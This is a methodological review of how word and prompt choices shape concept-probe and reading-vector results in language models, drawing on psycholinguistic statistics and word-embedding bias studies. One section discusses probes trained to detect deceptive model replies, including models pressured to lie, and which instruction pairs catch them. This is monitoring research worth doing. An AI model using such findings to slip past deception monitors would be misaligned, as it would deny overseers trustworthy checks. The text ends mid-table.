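### Why the other checks do not test the words

The authors also trained a reading vector on each of the eight "civic" contrasts and tested it on all eight. For example, the vector trained on "civic" and "professional" was tested on separating "civic" prompts from "independent" ones. Accuracy was perfect in 63 of the 64 combinations and 97.3 percent in the other. They take this as confirmation that the vectors capture civic-ness as a concept, but note that the result is expected because every contrast includes the word "civic".

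The shared word is enough to produce the whole result. Suppose "civic" and each of the reference words move the hidden state by one unit, all in perpendicular directions, as if the model saw no connection between any of them. The direction from "professional" to "civic" is then the "civic" arrow minus the "professional" arrow. Along that direction,

- a "civic" prompt has a dot product of 1;
- an "independent" prompt has a dot product of 0.

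The vector therefore separates "civic" from "independent" perfectly, and does the same for every other combination. This calculation doesn't depend on what "civic" means, so an invented adjective such as "blickish" would work just as well, as long as the model responded to it consistently.

Perfect accuracy also doesn't show that the eight contrasts share a single direction. In the same example, the difference between "civic" and "professional" and the difference between "civic" and "independent" have a dot product of 1, and each has a length of √2. Their cosine similarity is therefore 1/2, so the angle between them is 60 degrees. Eight directions separated from one another by 60 degrees would still give perfect accuracy everywhere.

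A matrix of this kind could be useful if the training and test pairs had no words in common, for example training on "communal" and "individual" and testing on "embedded" and "independent". Changing only the concept word wouldn't be enough, since a shared "individual" could produce the same effect as a shared "civic". The researchers would also need to report scores alongside accuracy. A pair counts as correct whenever the right prompt scores higher, so a direction that mostly reflected vocabulary could be accurate with only a small conceptual component.

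The study's stability tests varied only the scenarios. In 200 trials that each dropped five test texts, no primitive's score against its own reference word crossed 0.5. Role stayed between 0.076 and 0.087, and relationship between 0.941 and 0.970. Every trial used the same adjectives and reading vector, so these ranges don't show whether other words would give similar scores.

The 200 trials also add little information about the scenarios, because they mostly restate the standard errors. Repeated averages of 30 texts drawn from the same 35 should have a standard deviation equal to the standard error divided by √6. For relationship, this gives 0.013 / 2.45, or about 0.005, which matches the study's figure. The other three primitives also agree with the formula to within rounding.

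### Words as a sample

Psychologists have known for decades that the choice of words adds uncertainty to an experiment's results. Suppose 50 people recognise 20 short words faster than 20 long ones. If the statistical test only allows for differences between people, it supports a claim about those 40 words, not about short and long words in general. Clark criticised this practice in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). The test treats the words as a fixed effect, as if they were the only words of interest, when they should be a random effect, a sample from a larger population to which the researcher wants to generalise. On a Stanford University page about his research, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark calls the resulting claims "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

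Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often two of the usual tests, one that generalises over people and one that generalises over words, would show an effect that didn't exist. In extreme cases, each test's false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. If the intended rate were 5 percent, at least half of such experiments would show a false effect.

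In the civic study, the 35 dilemmas correspond to the people and the adjectives to the words. The standard errors treat the dilemmas as a sample and the adjectives as fixed. This is appropriate for a claim about the word "communal" on Llama 2, but the study's claim is about role.

The relationship score has a standard error of 0.013 across dilemmas. If we instead treat "accountable" and "answerable" as a random sample of the words that could stand for relationship, their average is 0.909 and the standard error is about 0.046. With only two words, a 95 percent interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, from roughly 0.33 to 1.49. The two words weren't actually chosen at random, so the interval shouldn't be taken literally. It mainly shows that two words are far too few to estimate how much the score varies from word to word.

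The main objection to Clark's remedy of treating words as random effects by default came from Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. Schuurman (2011) summarises their argument as saying that researchers don't always pick words at random, and that careful matching or counterbalancing can remove most of the bias. Matching means choosing words for each condition that are alike in other respects, such as how common they are. Counterbalancing means using the same items in every condition.

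The civic study counterbalances its training scenarios by using each one with both adjectives. It can't counterbalance the adjectives themselves, since they are the conditions, but it could match them, which would help with the problem of strong and weak adjectives. "Independent" is a common way to describe a person and "civic" is not, so a better-matched pair might be "public-spirited" and "self-reliant". The point about random selection also applies here. Perhaps a dozen English adjectives could reasonably stand for "civic" in this template, and testing them all would leave little need to generalise to others.

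### A crossed design

A more convincing test would combine every concept word with every reference word and calculate a score for each pair on each test text. One can then break the score down into parts:

score = overall average + concept word + reference word + particular pairing + test text + remainder

The concept-word part is how far a word such as "embedded" scores above or below the average for all words, across all reference words and texts. If the words for role differ little from one another and all score well below the words for relationship, the result for role doesn't depend on "communal". If the words for role differ among themselves as much as they differ from the words for relationship, the scores are not measuring the primitives. The pairing part captures cases such as "accountable" doing unusually badly against "independent". Multilevel models can estimate all of these parts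 together, and Baayen recommends them in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* in place of separate tests for people and for words.

The existing study fills in a small part of such a table. On Llama 2, it reports 20 of the 104 pairs that its 8 concept words and 13 reference words could form. Completing the table would take little extra computing. The 100 training scenarios are the same for every pair, so running the model once for each adjective and scenario (2,100 prompts in all) provides every hidden state needed to compute the 104 vectors by subtraction and principal component analysis. A better version would have five or six words for each primitive, which the current set lacks. It should also report distances before rescaling, because 0 and 1 are defined separately for each pair and a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in two cells.

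The table should also include pairs of adjectives unrelated to civic life, such as "musical" and "left-handed". A few hundred such pairs would show what scores the method gives when there is no civic content to find, and how often it gives one as low as −0.047 or as high as 0.954. This could take the place of the standard permutation test, which shuffles the labels and checks whether the result disappears. Ceresa and Ceresa write that their method rules out that test, and they are right that shuffling labels within pairs achieves nothing here, because principal component analysis finds the same line whichever end is called civic.

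The most useful test of the study's main claim would compare unrelated adjectives with "independent". If "a musical person" and "a left-handed person" also scored near zero, the low scores for "communal" and "civic" would be due to "independent" or the template. If they scored around 0.5 while half a dozen words for community stayed near zero, Ceresa and Ceresa would have much better evidence for a deficit in role than the swap to "embedded" provides.

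## Results when many alternative words are tried

Four swaps on one model are too few to show how much results vary with the choice of words. The earliest larger tests used word embeddings, a technique older than today's language models. A word embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. A program learns these numbers from the words that tend to appear nearby. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found human-like biases in these vectors. Pleasant words were closer to European-American names than to African-American ones, and career words were closer to male names than to female ones. To measure such associations, researchers have to define a concept like gender by a list of examples, called seed words. Other researchers soon began to check how much the results depended on these lists.

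### Scoring a word against seed words

Caliskan and colleagues' measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares a word *x* with two lists of seed words, *A* and *B*:

s(*x*) = average of cos(*x*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*x*, *b*) over *B*

The test adds up *s* for one list of target words and subtracts the total for a second list. If *A* contains career words, *B* contains family words, and the first list has male names and the second has female names, a positive result means that the male names are more closely associated with career words, relative to family words, than the female names are.

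A simpler measure needs only one pair of seed words. With *m* for the vector of "father" and *f* for the vector of "mother", it projects a word *w* onto the direction between them:

score = *w*·(*m* − *f*) / |*m* − *f*|

Here |*m* − *f*| is the length of the difference. Reading vectors use the same principle, but with hidden states instead of word vectors.

A researcher can also take the difference of the two cosines, as WEAT does, and get a different answer from the same seed words. Suppose "father" is (3, 0), "mother" is (0, 1) and "poetry" is (1, 1). "Poetry" is at 45 degrees to both seed words, so the cosines are equal and the word looks neutral. But its projection onto "father" minus "mother" is 2/√10, or about 0.63, which puts it on the male side only because the vector for "father" is longer.

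### How much the seed words matter

Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers and concluded that the lists were fragile. They did not release their code, so *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the experiments from the description and reproduced most of the results. One experiment measured the cosine similarity between the word "unpleasantness" and each of the "female" lists that different papers had used. The similarity varied widely, so a researcher's conclusion about bias against women could depend on which list they used.

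How researchers pair the words can matter too. When van der Togt and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the usual gender pairs, the resulting direction had male words at one end and female words at the other. After they shuffled the pairings, gendered words were still at the extremes, but "she" and "his" were now at the same end.

A four-word example shows why. The differences man − woman and he − she both roughly equal the gender direction, *G*. Swapping partners gives man − she and he − woman, which are *G* + *T* and *G* − *T*, where *T* is the direction from pronouns to nouns. If *G* and *T* are perpendicular, principal component analysis picks whichever is longer, which may be *T*. Subtracting one list's average from the other's avoids this problem because *T* cancels.

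According to *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021), Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that gender bias scores easily change in size and direction with a different gender pair, or even with a different form of the target word, such as a capitalised one.

Du, Fang and Nguyen's own results seem more reassuring at first. They trained embeddings on three bodies of text with two algorithms, 32 times each, and scored words against 23 gender pairs. They measured consistency across the pairs with Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic for questionnaires, and found it mostly acceptable (at least 0.7).

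Alpha describes the reliability of the whole set, though, and it rises with the number of items. If the items have equal variance and every two of them have the same correlation *r*, then for *n* items

alpha = *n*·*r* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when *r* is just over 0.09. The scores from "father" and "mother" could therefore be almost unrelated to those from "he" and "she", and the full set would still reach 0.7. The actual correlations may be much higher, but an acceptable alpha doesn't show that any single pair could replace the full set.

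Consistency also depended on the training text. Du and colleagues measured the gender bias of mathematics with eight target words. These gave consistent scores in embeddings trained on a science forum, but often inconsistent scores in embeddings trained on a history forum. A word list that works well for one model may therefore need rechecking for another.

Their least encouraging result was that agreement was generally low between three scoring rules, the cosine difference, the projection and a rule based on a word's 100 nearest neighbours. Scores from any two rules still correlated at 0.836 or higher for target words, so the rules may share broad trends but disagree on particular words and pairs.

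### From fixed vectors to hidden states

Some of these findings also apply to language models because they follow from arithmetic. The difference between two vectors depends on both, whether they are word embeddings or hidden states, and shuffling the partners causes the same problem for principal component analysis. The effects may differ in size, however. Gender pairs such as "he" and "she" are also unusually clear opposites, so results based on them may be too optimistic for concepts like citizenship.

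To use hidden states, a researcher has to put the word in a sentence and decide which token to read, choices that fixed vectors don't require. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) examined bias measures for BERT, a 2018 language model, and its relatives. They found that many of the measures were incompatible with one another and that the measures depended heavily on the sentence template, the seed words and the choice of vector. One adaptation of WEAT uses bland sentences so that the template adds no meaning of its own, but Delobelle and colleagues note that the templates may be less bland than intended. They recommend avoiding embedding-based measures and testing for bias in the tasks that people use the models for.

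Results can also vary between training runs. Du and colleagues retrained their embeddings 32 times and found that most scores stayed stable, with more exceptions among rare words. Researchers who study a large language model usually have only one training run, so they can't tell how much a word's direction would change in another.

### Directions towards one word from different starting points

Context helps with words that have several meanings. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built directions for steering a model from one word to another, such as from "treasury" to "bank". The model is prompted to guess a word from clues, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The direction is the average difference between the hidden states at the end of the two kinds of prompt, over roughly 130 pairs of clue lists.

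For comparison, they made a direction by subtracting the model's fixed input vector for "treasury" from the one for "bank". They tested this direction and the clue-based one on a sentence about the government moving public reserves. Llama 3.1 8B continued the sentence with a river bank when they used the fixed-vector direction, and with a bank for safekeeping when they used the clue-based one. Across 15 target words, in contexts that suited the target, a language model judge gave the clue-based directions an average score of 1.28 out of 2 and the fixed-vector directions 0.43.

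Wang and colleagues compared five directions towards each target word, each from a different starting word. The cosines between these directions were around 0.3 to 0.4 for the three targets they plotted, "bank", "clinic" and "guilt". This is far above chance for a space with thousands of dimensions, but two directions that share an endpoint should be somewhat similar anyway. In the earlier example with "civic", two directions with the same concept word and unrelated reference words had a cosine of 0.5, whatever "civic" meant.

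The measured values are lower than that, possibly because the clues for "bank" change with the word they have to distinguish it from, so the shared end is not quite the same. If we treat each direction as a common part plus a perpendicular part of its own, a cosine of 0.35 means the common part makes up only 35 percent of the squared length. The rest comes from the particular starting word and its clues.

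This experiment varies the reference word, not the concept word. Wang and colleagues filtered out synonyms of the target because they wanted distinct words to steer away from. For "responsibility", the starting words were "duty", "obligation", "charge", "liability" and "accountability". A near-synonym can be a poor reference word even if it would be a good replacement for the concept word. Subtracting "accountability" from "responsibility", for example, removes much of the meaning the two words share, including much of what someone studying civic responsibility would want to measure.

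### Rewording the text around a sentence

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) measured how often hidden states reveal that a sentence from a company report or news article is about environmental, social or governance matters. They placed each sentence in a wrapper, a fixed piece of text meant to direct the model's attention to the concept. For governance, they compared seven wrappers on three models. One was just the bare sentence, another added a short question, and the other five also defined governance.

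The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst wrappers, in percentage points. The concept vectors come from an algorithm that fits a nonlinear predictor and extracts the directions its predictions depend on most.

| Model | Top concept vector | Mean of five concept vectors | Linear probe, last token | Linear probe, average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.0 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
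| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.6 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

On Qwen, the top concept vector scored 76.4 percent with the bare sentence and 85.4 percent with the best wrapper, a gap of 9 points. Only 538 of the 2,000 governance sentences have a positive label, so a method that always answered "no" would be right about 73 percent of the time. The vector beat that baseline by only about 3 points with the bare sentence, compared with about 12 points with the best wrapper.

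Part of the spread is sampling error. An accuracy of 85 percent on 500 test sentences has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so seven equally good wrappers, each with its own test set, would typically spread over about 4 points by chance. These wrappers were all tested on the same sentences, which should reduce the chance spread. Even so, the probe's spread of 3 to 5 points is weaker evidence of a real effect than the concept vectors' spread of 7 to 9 points.

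Single words mattered less than definitions. Replacing "discuss" with "address" changed accuracy by at most 2.8 points. Ending the wrapper with a request to reason step by step, instead of just "Answer:", is unrelated to governance, but it changed one concept vector's accuracy on Gemma by 5.6 points. The best wrapper for the top concept vector differed between models.

Averaging over tokens probably helps because these models process text from left to right. When the sentence comes before the question, the hidden states at the sentence's tokens can't depend on how the question is worded. The last token comes after the whole wrapper, so any part of the wrapper can affect its hidden state.

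A classifier that saw only which words and two-word phrases each sentence contained reached 85.6 percent on governance, compared with 86.4 percent for the best probe, so vocabulary alone predicts most of the labels in this dataset. Hazenoot and colleagues also tried a fixed list of 16 governance terms. Its F1 score, which falls when a method misses cases or raises false alarms, was 0.128, compared with 0.733 for the best probe. The useful vocabulary is evidently much wider than the words a researcher would think to list.

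### Different instructions for a deception probe

The largest reported effect of an instruction comes from work on deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the facts used as replies, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pairs follow the pattern of Zou and colleagues' honesty prompts. Natarajan and colleagues scored each probe by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

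On Gemma 2 9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUC, the layer 2.7 percent, the training facts 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 percent.

Some of the pairs rephrased a general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, but others targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, so the 70.6 percent figure does not isolate the effect of wording. Natarajan and colleagues attribute the effect to meaning because, in their view, each instruction picks out a different deceptive intent, while changing the facts changes only the subject matter. They conclude that developers should choose probes for the kind of deception that worries them most.

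Natarajan and colleagues' best evidence comes from artificial test sets for 16 kinds of deception. For 8 of the 16 kinds, the probe trained for that kind ranked among the top three of the 16 probes, compared with about 3 kinds expected by chance. On a benchmark where models face pressure to lie, the standard "honest person" and "deceptive person" pair had an AUC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The pair about lying under pressure reached 0.697. The researchers picked that pair after seeing the results, but it also scored highest in nine of ten random halves of the data.

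Other results fit this account less well. In half the cases, a probe's name was a poor guide to what it detected best. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, even though a forged document has little in common with a white lie. "Counterfeit", a near-synonym of "forgery", was in a group of its own. The instructions were written by a language model and may differ in more than the kind of deception they name, so the split between "forgery" and "counterfeit" could come from either their wording or a difference in how the probed model represents the two concepts.

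### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The usual remedy is to average over many words. If each word adds its own quirks to a common direction, the quirks partly cancel. We can work out how much in the invented model from the start, where the concept moves the hidden state by 1 and the word's own mark moves it by 3. Give each of *n* concept words a mark of the same size in its own perpendicular direction, and average their directions. A text with the concept but none of the words then scores

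1 / (1 + 9/*n*)

With one word this is 0.1, as before. It takes 9 words to reach 0.5 and 81 to reach 0.9.

The calculation assumes that the marks have nothing in common, and real lists rarely meet that condition. The adjectives that someone might choose for "civic" tend to be formal, approving and unusual as descriptions of a person. If *b* is the size of the mark that all the words share and *w* is the size of each word's own mark, the score becomes

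1 / (1 + *b*² + *w*²/*n*)

Adding words reduces only the last term. The table compares a list with no shared mark to one where *b*² is 1 and *w*² is 8. Each word's total mark is 3 in both lists.

| Number of words | Score with no shared mark | Score with a shared mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

With the shared mark, the score cannot exceed 0.5, however many words are used. The mark also makes the words agree more closely with one another, so a researcher could mistake the bias for reliability.

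Van der Togt and colleagues describe several ways a whole list can become biased. Lists from crowd workers can contain the workers' stereotypes, and lists of names or occupations from government data tend to reflect the United States. Researchers also reuse lists from earlier papers, so two studies may agree because they share the same bias. Using one reference word throughout has a similar effect. If a dozen concept words are each contrasted with "independent", averaging the results does not remove what is particular to "independent".

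Wang and colleagues tested averaging the opposite way, with one target word and five starting words. If the cosines between the five directions are all 0.35, the average should have a cosine of about 0.85 with their common part, compared with about 0.6 for a single direction. The average steered better, raising the score in contexts that suited the target from 1.28 to 1.46. In contexts that suited a related starting word left out of the average, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the words included and 0.23 for unrelated contexts. So the common part partly extends to new starting words. It also contains everything specific to the target word, which Wang and colleagues wanted for steering but which would be a flaw in a measurement of the concept.

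Averaging also assumes that the words all stand for the same concept. If there are several kinds of deception, as Natarajan and colleagues argue, an average over their instructions would blend those kinds and could miss one that a single well-chosen instruction pair detects. Averaging "participatory" with "law-abiding" might likewise produce a conception of citizenship that nobody holds. Studies therefore need to report the scores for individual words alongside the average, ideally from a crossed design that also varies the reference word.

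### Building a concept from a dictionary

Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, take averaging much further. They get their words from a multilingual version of WordNet, which groups words that share a meaning, such as "car", "automobile" and "auto", and links them to Spanish words such as "coche". They built over 100,000 concepts from more than 50 million words.

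They use the vectors from the model's output vocabulary, one per token, which the model compares with its final hidden state to choose the next token. For single-token words, estimating a concept only requires subtracting the average vector of the whole vocabulary from each word's vector and averaging the results. But single-token words make up less than 1 percent of the database for most models. Averaging the token vectors of a longer word would lose their order. In Gemma 2, for example, the tokens "ad" and "mit" form "admit" in one order and "mitad", Spanish for "half", in the other.

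Valois and colleagues represent a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors. Mathematicians call such a sequence a frame if no vector in it is a weighted sum of the others. They represent a concept as the average of the frames of its words. They found that more than 99 percent of words meet the condition for a frame, which makes the method workable. But this is weak evidence that models represent words as frames, because a few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always meet that condition.

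Using several languages is an advantage because "car" and "coche" have different spellings and appear next to different words, so the features specific to each word should cancel better than those of two English synonyms. The output vectors are less helpful for interpreting hidden states because, like the old embeddings, they are the same in every context. "Bank" would contribute the same vectors to the concept of a lender as to that of a riverside.

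A researcher could instead take the word lists from WordNet, put each word in a sentence and average the hidden states. The context would help pick out the right meaning of each word, and the researcher would not have to choose the synonyms. But WordNet's editors would then decide which words express the same concept, and for a contested concept such as democracy, their decision would still need justification.

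## Probes trained on passages that imply the concept

A researcher can write a definition of the concept instead of choosing a word for it, collect many passages that fit the definition and many that don't, and train a probe to tell them apart. No single word then has to stand for the concept. But passages about democracy tend to share some vocabulary, so the probe may still depend on word choice, now in the training data rather than the prompt.

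Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, took this approach for the concepts of ambition, investigation, envy and democracy. They want probes that use little compute and can monitor a model continuously. They consider Zou and colleagues' method unsuitable because each check needs a separate prompt that names the concept.

### A definition and 10,270 passages

The researchers define democracy as a system of government in which the people hold the power to decide, directly or through elected representatives, with equal rights, the rule of law and leaders who answer to the people. They refined their definitions by independently labelling trial examples and adding any feature they had relied on that the draft lacked. Someone who thinks of democracy as only majority rule would label some passages differently. But readers can see which conception the researchers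 chose, whereas the conception behind a probe built on "civic" depends on whatever the model learned about the word.

They then produced the passages as follows:

1. Take one to three consecutive sentences from a Project Gutenberg book as a template. They kept 30,000 templates that were coherent and about people.
2. Ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for a passage with the same order of subjects and verbs in which the concept is obvious, and for another that has nothing to do with it. Change the setting every five examples, for instance from politics to sport.
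3. Ask GPT-4o to label every passage again using the definition, and keep only the pairs with opposite labels.
4. Delete any pair in which either passage names the concept, which for democracy means any word containing "democra".

This left 10,270 democracy passages, or 5,135 pairs. One template described a Confederate general with the powers of his rank. It produced passages about a council member whose authority comes from the people's trust and a United Nations diplomat with the influence of the post.

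The instructions told GPT-4o to "try to minimize" keywords such as "vote", "representative" and "collective" but did not ban political vocabulary, and the deletion step caught only "democra". Of the five positive democracy passages printed in the paper, two contain "civic engagement", and one of those also contains "collective". The civic study's concept word therefore appears in some passages meant to imply democracy, but five examples are too few to show how often.

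The negative passages create a different problem, because the prompt asked for text that was irrelevant to democracy and didn't show its opposite either. The set should therefore contain no coups or rigged elections. A probe could tell the two sets apart by recognising public affairs as a subject, and it might then give a high score to an account of a dictatorship. The changing settings reduce this risk, since a negative passage can also be about politics. One printed example is about a governor who has given up his old campaign methods.

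Four people labelled the examples used to check GPT-4o on ambition and envy, and they agreed substantially. For democracy, arguably the most contested of the four concepts, one annotator labelled 600 examples, and GPT-4o matched 92 percent of the labels. The annotator judged only whether democracy was present. The five printed positives mostly sound approving, with phrases about commitment and unity, while two of the negatives contain mild complaints, so a probe could also pick up the difference in tone. It would also help to show people both passages in a pair and ask what else differs.

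### Accuracy by layer

Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on seven open models: Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy on democracy for three of these models, using the hidden state at the last token of each passage. The full probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. The smaller probes use only 20, 40 or 80 numbers, which principal component analysis derives from the hidden state.

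| Model | Layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 71 | 80 | 88 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 72 | 74 | 80 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 (last) | 86 | 89 | 92 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 68 | 78 | 85 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 69 | 77 | 83 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 (last) | 86 | 88 | 90 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 95 |
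| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 (last) | 84 | 87 | 88 | 95 |

The full probes reach 94 to 96 percent in the middle and last layers. At layer 1 they do worse than the 80-weight probes on Llama and Qwen, probably because they overfit. Llama's full probe fits 4,096 weights to about 7,200 passages.

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, not a person's. If GPT-4o agreed with the annotator on 92 percent of these passages too, a probe that agrees with GPT-4o on 96 percent of them would agree with the annotator on between 88 and 96 percent, depending on how much the two sets of disagreements overlap. The true range is probably higher, because keeping only pairs with opposite labels should have removed some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

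### How much words alone can do

A model looks up a fixed input embedding for each token before its first layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged these embeddings over each passage and trained a probe for ambition on the averages. On Llama 3 8B, the probe reached 87 percent.

Such a probe can only count words. If *w* is the list of weights and *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the embeddings of the passage's *n* tokens, then, apart from a constant,

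score = *w*·(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n* = (*w*·*e*₁ + … + *w*·*e*ₙ)/*n*

Each token adds a fixed amount to the score wherever it appears, so "the council overruled the mayor" and "the mayor overruled the council" get the same score.

On the same model, the full ambition probe reached 92 percent at the last token of the last layer. Word counting alone reached 87 percent, which is 37 of the probe's 42 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

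The input embedding of the last token alone gives close to 50 percent, as expected, because that token is usually a full stop or a quotation mark. One layer later, the full democracy probe at the same position reaches 79 percent on Llama and 89 percent on Gemma. Layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so that position may already contain something close to a word count after one layer.

The 87 percent doesn't prove that the later probes count words, because two methods can reach the same labels in different ways. The figures also show that the last-layer probe isn't just copying the word counter. Even if it got every passage right that the word counter did, it must also have got at least 38 percent of the word counter's mistakes right (5 of the remaining 13 percentage points). There would be a much better case that a probe uses meaning if it did well on the passages the word counter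 got wrong, and on another set where neither single words nor word pairs predict the label.

### Controls that a word counter would pass

Abdelwahab and colleagues ran three controls to check that the information comes from the model and not from the probe's learning, but a probe that only counted words could pass all three.

In the first, they shuffled the labels of the training passages and tested the probe on the true labels. Accuracy fell to around 50 percent. A word counter's accuracy would fall to that level too, because after shuffling, "election" appears as often in passages labelled negative as in those labelled positive.

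In the second, they randomised the tokens fed to the model during training, and accuracy was again near 50 percent. Randomising the tokens destroys a passage's vocabulary as well as its meaning.

The third control was to use smaller probes. A probe with forty weights is too small to memorise thousands of passages, so good accuracy suggests that the model represents something useful in a compact form. But that could still be vocabulary, because a running total of political words is a single number and could lie along one of the main directions in which passages differ.

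Hewitt and Liang proposed a different kind of control in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (2019), which Abdelwahab and colleagues cite. It applies to tasks that label individual words, such as identifying parts of speech. In the control task, each word type gets a random label and keeps it everywhere, so every "dog" might have label 7. They train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences with the same assignments. A probe can only succeed by recognising the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. It measures how much better the probe does on the real task than would be expected from memorising a label for each word.

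Any probe fails on shuffled labels because they have no pattern to learn. The control instead assigns labels by word type, which creates a pattern, and measures how easily the probe learns it. To adapt this to passages, a researcher could give every word a random score and label each passage by whether its average score is above or below the median. If a probe learned these labels nearly as well as it learned democracy, that would show that the hidden states carry enough information about vocabulary to support a high score without representing the concept. A poor result would be less conclusive, because a few words strongly indicate a political topic, and a probe may detect them more easily than it detects an average of random scores.

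A word-count classifier trained on the same passages is a simpler baseline. In Hazenoot and colleagues' study, one came within a point of the best probe for governance.

### Following a concept through a story

For a harder test, Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 stories for each concept. Every story has three paragraphs of ten sentences, joined by two transition sentences, and only the transitions contain the concept. The researchers ran the existing probes after each word and averaged the output across stories.

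On Llama 3 8B, the ambition probe's output at the latest token rose above 0.5 during the transitions and fell again afterwards. This pattern disappeared when the test used a running average of all hidden states so far. The researchers conclude that the model's grasp of the concept goes beyond a bag of words, which ignores word order.

The running average is a weak baseline, though. The probes were trained on passages of one to three sentences, in which any telling words make up a good part of the text. In a story, the first transition is the eleventh sentence, so it contributes only about 1/11 of the running average, and the second contributes about 1/22. The average therefore dilutes the telling words whether or not the model understands them. The state at the latest token could be a word count that favours recent words, which would also rise and fall. Averaging the input embeddings over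 the current sentence alone would be a much fairer comparison.

The researchers also used the same stories to choose the layer that tracked each concept best, which makes the curves look somewhat better than they would on new stories. On six of the seven models, the best layer for democracy was earlier than the one for ambition (layer 7 versus 13 on Llama, 5 versus 20 on the smallest Qwen). This may be because democracy has more obvious vocabulary, but other differences between the two sets of stories could explain it.

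The test shows that the probes respond to local changes in a long text and not just to its overall subject. This is useful for monitoring, whether the probes detect specific words or their meaning.

### Vectors from two million matched stories

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built vectors for 1,036 concepts from more tightly controlled texts. They paired each concept with a named opposite, such as "admitting error" with "hiding error", because they think a concept alone doesn't determine a direction. They defined each contrast in one or two sentences. Two language models then wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten situations for each combination. Each situation has one story for each side of the contrast, with the same characters in both. This produced 1,000 stories per side and about two million in total, for roughly $500.

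To calculate each vector, Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each story, skipping its first 50 tokens, and then took the mean difference between the two sides. They did this for the base and chat versions of Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The stories rarely contain the name of the side they illustrate, and for the median pair none do.

The vectors separate new stories almost perfectly, even when the language, genre or generator was left out of training (median AUC of at least 0.993). Because they work in a new language, they can't depend on English spelling, but they could still depend on a word such as "sorry", since a model may represent its Spanish and German equivalents in much the same way.

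Scherbakov and colleagues also looked for the concepts in real text. From 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages, they picked the 128 texts that scored highest for each side of each pair, then had another language model judge whether the highlighted phrases clearly expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example on every model family. But only about half of the picks (49 to 54 percent) contained a confirmed phrase, even though they were the top thousandth of the texts. The judge was also told which side each phrase was supposed to express, which may have made it more likely to confirm them. Running the same check on randomly highlighted phrases would measure any such bias.

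Steering the models by adding the vectors to their hidden states changed what they wrote. A language model judge rated the text for expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the combined score at the best settings was between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2. For 20 pairs on Qwen, the 20 words most typical of the concept's stories also rose from 1.87 percent of the output to 3.99 percent at the strongest setting. This increase had a correlation of only 0.36 with the steering score, so the score reflected more than the use of typical words.

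### What happens when the telling words are removed

In an appendix to the paper, Scherbakov and colleagues test how much of these results vocabulary could explain. Matched stories share characters and plot, but the two sides still use different words. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A scorer that used only the words and two-word phrases in the English stories separated the two sides with an AUC of 0.986 for the median pair. Removing the 107 most common function words, such as "the" and "to", only lowered this to 0.984. Matching the stories therefore did little to prevent the two sides from being told apart by vocabulary. The scorer did less well on some pairs, including egoism against altruism (0.719) and truthfulness against lying (0.834), where both sides use similar words to mean different things.

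For ten pairs, they then replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and recalculated the vectors on Qwen. For five of these pairs, the table gives the cosine between the new and original vectors, and how well words alone (excluding function words) separated the stories before the replacement.

| Concept | Cosine after replacing distinctive words | Cosine after replacing 60 other words | AUC from words alone |
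|---|---|---|---|
| self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
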